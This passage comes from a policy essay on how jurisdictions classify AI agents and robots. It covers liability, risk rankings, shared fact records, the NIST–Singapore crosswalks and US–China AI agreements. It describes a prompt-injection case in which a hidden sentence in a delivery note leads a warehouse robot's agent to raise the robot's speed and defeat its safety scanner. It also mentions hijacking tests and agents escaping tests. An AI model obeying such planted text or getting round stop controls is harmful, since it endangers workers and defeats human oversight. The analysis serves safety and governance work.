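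The Machinery Regulation could cover the link, because it requires control systems to withstand foreseeable attacks. If the manufacturer supplied the agent, a regulator could argue that the robot failed this requirement. If the warehouse added the agent, the manufacturer would reply that its robot worked properly. The warehouse might then take on the manufacturer's duties, but only if adding the agent was a "substantial modification", which is a change the manufacturer did not foresee that creates or increases a risk and requires certain new protective measures.

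Workplace inspectors in the UK or the US could also trace the injury to the delivery note, since an employer's duty isn't limited to particular causes. But no specific rule requires the employer to test the agent for hijacking beforehand.

The evidence in this case could be scattered too. The warehouse has the delivery note, a cloud company may have the agent's log, and the robot has a record of its speed. *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）* (Chen, Yuan and Li, 2026), from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, recommends establishing who chooses the model, who sets its permissions, who can stop the robot remotely and who holds the records. The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous machines to record the decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year. If the agent doesn't count as a safety system, this duty would not cover the decision that led to the injury.

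A similar sequence led to a real accident that involved no language model or attacker. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* describes a worker labelling pallets beside an automated vehicle in May 2019. Someone had changed the vehicle's software so that it treated a previously excluded area as free. The vehicle set down a pallet of tiles there and pinned the worker, dislocating and fracturing their hip. A colleague pressed an emergency stop, but it failed. An agent that edits the vehicle's map could let a stranger make the same kind of change with a one-sentence instruction.

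### One category or two

The argument for a single category is that the same model can fail in the same way with or without a body. The hidden sentence in the delivery note works like a hidden sentence in a complaint to the refund agent, and better resistance to such attacks would help both systems. In the first part of their series, Chen and colleagues treat data, the model, the agent, physical action and feedback as one continuous system. They argue that a company has to examine how information becomes a judgement and how that judgement becomes a movement. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that the risks of newer embodied systems include deliberate physical harm, and that policies for industrial robots and self-driving cars don't cover all of these risks.

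One argument for classifying robots and vehicles separately from software agents is that they can cause permanent injuries, such as a crushed hand, whereas a shop can sometimes recover a mistaken refund. A software agent can also stop between steps, while a moving robot may need 1.4 metres to stop. Engineers can measure speed, force and distance, so an inspector can certify a robot against numerical limits. MLex (2026) reports that speakers at a summit in Singapore compared embodied AI's problems to those of aviation and industrial machinery, and favoured continuous testing over a single certificate.

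Even stopping can be dangerous for some robots. A wheeled robot usually stays upright without power, but a humanoid may fall on someone, so it needs a safe posture that a software agent does not. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes a robot designed for close contact with workers. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) reports that the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

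Many safety engineers would go further and keep AI out of the safety function altogether, a position EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) takes in its title. Prompts can't stop a simple scanner from triggering the brakes, but in the example, the agent made the scanner ineffective without tampering with it, by raising the robot's speed. A scanner also can't detect every kind of harm. It may stop an arm from hitting someone, but not from putting bleach in a drinking bottle. The model has to recognise that danger itself, and the experiments with robot arms suggest that current models often don't.

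It therefore makes sense to separate robots and vehicles from software agents when classifying physical hazards and their tests, provided that each category also covers failures that pass from one to the other. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argue that physical AI needs dedicated safety work. The fall in refusals supports them, because a single category could encourage developers to reuse tests done in text. For the warehouse, a useful joint test would put malicious sentences in delivery notes and check whether the robot could still stop in time.

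Self-driving cars have less in common with software agents than the warehouse robot does. Calling a car that only drives an agent would add little, because it has a narrow task, its own approval system and a human driver as a benchmark. That would change if the car also had an assistant that read the owner's messages and could choose where to stop or when to unlock the doors. Whether outside text can change what a machine does is a better test for grouping it with agents than its physical form.

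## Whether the classifications can be reconciled

A company that sells the same warehouse robot in Shanghai, Berlin and Chicago has to describe it to authorities that base their classifications on different facts. People who want to reconcile the frameworks may be seeking a shared vocabulary, a crosswalk or a single ranking. A shared vocabulary would give words such as "agent" and "incident" the same meaning everywhere. A crosswalk would match one framework's categories with another's, so the company could reuse some of its paperwork. A single ranking would order all agents by danger, and every authority would accept it.

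Governments can pursue these aims separately. Japan and the United States compared their terms in April 2024 and their concepts that September, according to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a list of such mappings. Governments can make both kinds of comparison but cannot produce a single ranking, as the example of two agents shows.

### Two agents that no single order can rank

Suppose one agent suggests the order in which emergency department staff should see patients, and a nurse approves each suggestion before anyone acts on it. Another agent runs a hobby server for an online game with 40 players, and it bans cheaters, installs add-ons and restarts the machine without asking anyone.

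A scheme based on use ranks the triage agent as riskier than the game agent, because a triage mistake could kill someone, while a mistake on the game server only disrupts a game. A scheme based on autonomy ranks the game agent higher. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement. At one end, a person reviews and approves every action, as the nurse does. At the other, the agent needs no approval, although someone may audit its actions later.

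A single order that preserved both rankings would have to put the triage agent both above and below the game agent. An authority could still produce an order by combining the scores, but it would have to overrule one of the schemes. Suppose it scores each agent from 1 to 5 on use and on autonomy, and gives use a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

score = *w* × use + (1 − *w*) × autonomy

If use has weight *w* and autonomy has weight 1 − *w*, the triage agent, with 5 for use and 1 for autonomy, scores 1 + 4*w*. The game agent has the opposite marks, so it scores 5 − 4*w*. The triage agent ranks higher when *w* is above 0.5 and lower when it is below, so the ranking depends entirely on the chosen weight. China's draft grading standard takes the strictest mark, which would give both agents a 5 and no longer show that the triage agent ranks higher on use and the game agent higher on autonomy.

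Some comparisons are easier. If the hospital dropped the nurse's approval, its agent would rank at least as high as the game agent on both measures, and neither scheme would object. But such cases become rarer as the number of measures grows. If two agents' positions on *k* measures were independent, with no ties, the chance that one agent ranked higher on all of them would be:

2 × (½)ᵏ

If the measures were independent, the chance that they would all rank two agents in the same order would be 50% for two measures, about 6% for five and less than 1% for eight. Real measures are related, since people tend to give more tools to more capable models, so the true figures would be higher. Many pairs of agents would still have no order that everyone accepted.

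A single ranking can work within one organisation. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company based in Singapore, ranks its own IT requests by scoring each type on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos chose the criteria and bears most of the consequences of a mistake, so it doesn't need anyone else to accept its priorities.

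### A common record of facts

Authorities could instead share a record of the facts about each agent and each use it to assign their own labels. The record would need to include every fact that any of the schemes uses. The table uses invented details to show what the record might contain for the two agents.

| Field | Triage agent | Game agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations | The same model |
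| Tools | Patient notes, draft priority list | Server controls, player chat, web search |
| Permissions | Can read notes and write drafts | Full control of one rented server |
| Human approval | A nurse approves every suggestion and changes 6% of them | None; the owner reads the logs once a week |
| Intended use | Prioritising emergency patients | Running an online game |
| Actual use | The same | The same, plus answering the owner's email |
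| Scale | 90,000 patients a year | 40 players |
| Body | None | None |
| Tested abilities | Missed 3 of 1,000 simulated emergencies; hijacked in 2 of 200 attempts | Never tested |
| Incidents | Two wrong priorities, both corrected by a nurse | Deleted a saved game, later restored |

The EU classifies an agent by its intended use. Annex III of the AI Act lists emergency patient triage, so the triage agent is high-risk, and the nurse's approval doesn't change that. Running a game matches none of the listed uses, so the game agent is not high-risk.

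The record's row on human approval gives each agent a label for autonomy. On IMDA's four degrees of involvement, the triage agent is the most supervised and the game agent the least. The two labels rank the agents in opposite orders, and the same record supports both. California would classify the model instead. Both agents run on a model above its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the model counts as a frontier model and the duties fall on its developer.

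The record separates intended use from actual use because the EU classifies a system mainly by what its provider says it is for, while an insurer or a security team would care more about what it does. The game agent's access to its owner's email matters to them because a stranger could send the agent a hidden instruction by email.

The figure for changed suggestions is included because approval can become a habit. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. If the nurse approved each of the 90,000 suggestions within a second, an authority would have good reason to treat the agent as unsupervised.

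Test results need similar detail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that evaluation reports document the system's version and environment, the task, how the testers drew out the system's abilities, and what counted as success. Without these details, readers couldn't tell whether 2 hijackings in 200 attempts meant that the agent was secure or that the attacks were weak.

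China has proposed part of such a record. The registration platform in its *Implementation Opinions* would let people look up an agent's developer, deployment method, communication protocols, declared capabilities and compliance certificates, according to the Consensus. These details would help an investigator identify an agent, but an EU authority would also need to know the agent's purpose, and an authority that grades agents by scale would need to know how many people the agent affects.

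A common record would have problems. The companies that fill it in have reasons to describe their agents as harmless. Some systems create agents for a single task and delete them minutes later, so authorities would probably need one record for each design instead of each copy. The record would also go out of date whenever someone replaced an agent's model or added a tool. A public list of permissions and hijacking rates would help attackers choose targets, so some fields would have to stay confidential.

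Even with the same facts, assessors would not always classify an agent the same way. Two reasonable assessors could give the hospital booking agent discussed earlier different grades under China's draft standard. But they could at least find out whether they disagreed about the facts or about how to interpret them.

### What the NIST–Singapore crosswalks join

The most developed official crosswalks connect NIST's guidance with AI Verify, Singapore's framework for testing AI systems. *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes the 2023 version as the first joint mapping either government had completed with another. *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*, a guide from the think tank FPF, says the crosswalk is meant to show how adopting one framework can help an organisation meet the criteria of the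 other.

The mapping in NIST (2023) is broad. It matches a single item, on having policies and procedures for AI risk, with Singaporean checks under nine headings, from transparency to fairness. The later version, NIST (2025), is much more detailed and lists the matching checks for each of more than 200 actions that NIST suggests for generative AI.

A crosswalk saves a company from comparing the two texts itself, but it loses detail. For example, the 2025 crosswalk matches 19 NIST actions with the same accountability check, so a company that has passed the check can't tell from the crosswalk which of those actions it has completed. The crosswalk matches only one NIST action with a check under human agency and oversight. Other checks may cover parts of that subject, but the crosswalk offers little help in deciding when a person should approve an agent's actions. NIST wrote its list of actions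 in 2024, when few companies used agents.

The crosswalks avoid the ranking problem because they match management tasks with checks and don't assign agents to classes. NIST also warns that listing a crosswalk doesn't mean either document fully covers the other. Its list includes mappings to Japanese and South Korean guidance and to international standards, but none to a Chinese framework.

Matching risk categories would be harder than matching tasks. The EU's AI Act treats deception as a harm to users, while TC260 treats it as a defect in a model (see the earlier coverage table). A crosswalk that matched the two entries would imply that a developer who had dealt with one had also dealt with the other. Eticas partly avoided this problem in its mapping of 18 frameworks by distinguishing close matches from weak ones.

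### What Singapore's frameworks and the international reports share

IMDA's framework comes closest to a common record. Version 1.5, which reflects comments from more than 60 companies, lists factors that affect the severity of a failure, such as access to sensitive data and whether someone can reverse the agent's actions. It also lists factors that affect the likelihood of failure, such as autonomy, the complexity of the task and reliance on an outside supplier. Access to external systems appears in both lists because an agent with this access can do more damage and is easier to attack. An authority in another country could use most of these factors without adopting Singapore's priorities. But IMDA presents its lists as incomplete, and two organisations could weigh the same factors differently.

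The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, an action-based method from Khoo and colleagues, gives organisations in any sector a common list of capabilities and links each risk to safeguards. However, some entries combine facts that should be recorded separately. For example, the framework defines "official communication" as publishing statements for an organisation without human oversight. If a manager had to approve each statement, the agent would no longer be classified as having this capability, even though its software had not changed.

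Khoo and colleagues suggest that organisations keep only risks supported by academic research or industry case studies. This limits speculation, but it leaves out new kinds of failure until someone has studied or experienced them. Organisations also choose which risks to include, so two organisations' ARC lists for the same agent may differ.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contributes mainly to a shared vocabulary, since it neither ranks risks nor recommends policies. Other documents share its terms, for example the Singapore Consensus, which uses the same strict definition of loss of control.

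The Consensus has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including American and Chinese developers. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, each drawing on texts from governments and other official bodies. The strongest agreement is on least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. Singapore advises developers to limit each agent's tools, and China's industry ministry advises organisations not to let agents use administrator accounts. The game agent would violate both recommendations because it has full control of its server.

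But this mapping puts texts with very different legal force side by side. The Consensus describes version 2.0 of TC260's framework as "mandating" certain controls, although the framework is advisory. It compares the framework with articles of the AI Act that are binding for high-risk systems. A company that relied on the mapping alone could mistake a recommendation for a legal duty.

The Consensus also leaves out some difficult cases. Its main report excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The companion report covers agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that work as engineered and effectively pursue the wrong goals. The main report discusses loss of control as a subject for research, so it doesn't connect the frameworks' different categories.

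Even the word "agent" has two definitions in the Consensus. The main report's definition requires a system to act with little or no human oversight, while the companion report's is based on four abilities: perception, planning, memory and execution. The triage agent could meet the second definition if it has memory, but the nurse's constant supervision would probably exclude it from the first.

### Shared words and different purposes

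Backer's comparison of thirteen instruments, summarised on Legal Theory Blog, gives a deeper reason to doubt that common words will lead to common labels. Behind the shared vocabulary, Backer finds competing ideas of what governance is for:

| Issuer | Main purpose, in Backer's reading |
|---|---|
| EU | Protecting fundamental rights |
| Singapore | Market integrity |
| Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five countries | Cybersecurity |
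| Canada | Holding officials to account |
| African Union | Development and closing gaps in capability |
| China | Socialist modernisation, coordinated by party and state |
| United States | Market sovereignty combined with national security |

A framework's purpose affects what its terms require in practice. Suppose a government office uses an agent to assess benefit claims, and every framework calls for "human oversight". Under a framework meant to protect rights, the overseer should look for claimants whom the agent has treated unfairly, while under one meant for cybersecurity, the overseer should look for stolen passwords and unusual network traffic. These jobs need different training, and someone who does one well might miss the problems that the other is meant to catch.

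The provisions for stopping an agent support Backer's contrary point that the operative texts may differ less than the rhetoric. According to the Singapore Consensus, the EU's AI Act calls for a way to interrupt a high-risk system, such as a stop button. Version 2.0 of TC260's framework called for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for highly autonomous operations. IMDA recommends a kill switch that the agent can't tamper with. A single well-designed switch could probably satisfy all three.

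The texts differ more on which agents need the switch. The EU's rule would cover the triage agent because of its use, but not the game agent. TC260's advice fits the game agent better because of its autonomy. Both of Backer's observations can therefore be right, because the frameworks have moved closer together on controls than on the classes that determine where those controls apply.

Agreement on controls may also be weaker evidence than it looks. The Consensus treats a principle as a sign of convergence when several sources have independently adopted or recommended it. Backer suggests that institutions imitate each other as they benchmark and survey one another's work. If one agency copied a control from another, their agreement would not show that two groups of experts had separately found it to be sound.

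Backer adds that none of the instruments adequately addresses what happens when agents carry out governance themselves instead of assisting people who do. A common record could make this question more urgent, because an authority with millions of records might well use agents to check them.

### What the United States and China agreed

After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, China and the US, the two countries with the most advanced AI industries, began by announcing a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting planned for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

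The US and China used different names for the technology in their official statements. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". But in the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents" and China's State Council announced one for "AI incidents".

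That difference is harmless because both governments know they mean the same technology. The word "incident" is more likely to cause trouble, and the quoted statements don't define it. An official who thought an incident required serious damage might not report an agent that escaped from a test but caused no damage, while an official in the other country might expect a call within the hour. The governments could avoid part of this problem by agreeing on which facts to exchange about each event.

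At the September summit, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Donald Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in two ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved. An agent that chose a patrol boat's route by itself would break the first, broader rule but probably not the second.

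"Involved" is also vague, since on IMDA's scale it could describe an officer who approves every action or one who only watches. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement also concerns military decisions, so it wouldn't change how either country classifies a triage agent or a refund agent.

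### A fair test

An experiment could show how far the classifications differ. Assessors from China, the EU, Singapore, the UK and the US would each label the same 100 agents under every scheme, using translated copies of the same rules. If assessors from different countries agreed when they used the same scheme, but the schemes gave different results, those differences would come from the rules. If assessors disagreed even when using the same scheme, its categories would be too vague to reconcile with those of other schemes.

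The researchers would have to correct for agreement by chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, where *pₒ* is the share of cases on which two assessors agree and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) ÷ (1 − *pₑ*)

Suppose two assessors each call 20 of the 100 agents high-risk and agree on 76 agents overall. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of agents. Kappa is then (0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Despite agreeing on 76% of agents overall, the assessors agreed on only 8 of the 32 that at least one of them called high-risk.

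The same experiment could test the common record by giving half of the assessors full records and the other half ordinary product descriptions. If the records didn't improve agreement, authorities would have little reason to pay for them. The set of agents should include pairs that differ in one fact, such as whether a nurse approves the suggestions, to show which facts change a label.

To test Backer's contrary view, researchers could remove the preambles and issuers' names from the texts, then have lawyers list the duties that each text creates for each agent. If the lists were much alike, the texts would differ less in the duties they create than in their rhetoric.

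High agreement wouldn't prove that a scheme was good. Assessors would almost always agree on whether a model had passed a training computation threshold, because they would only have to compare two numbers, but they would learn little about what the agent could do. The researchers should therefore follow the 100 agents for several years and check which labels best predicted which agents caused harm.
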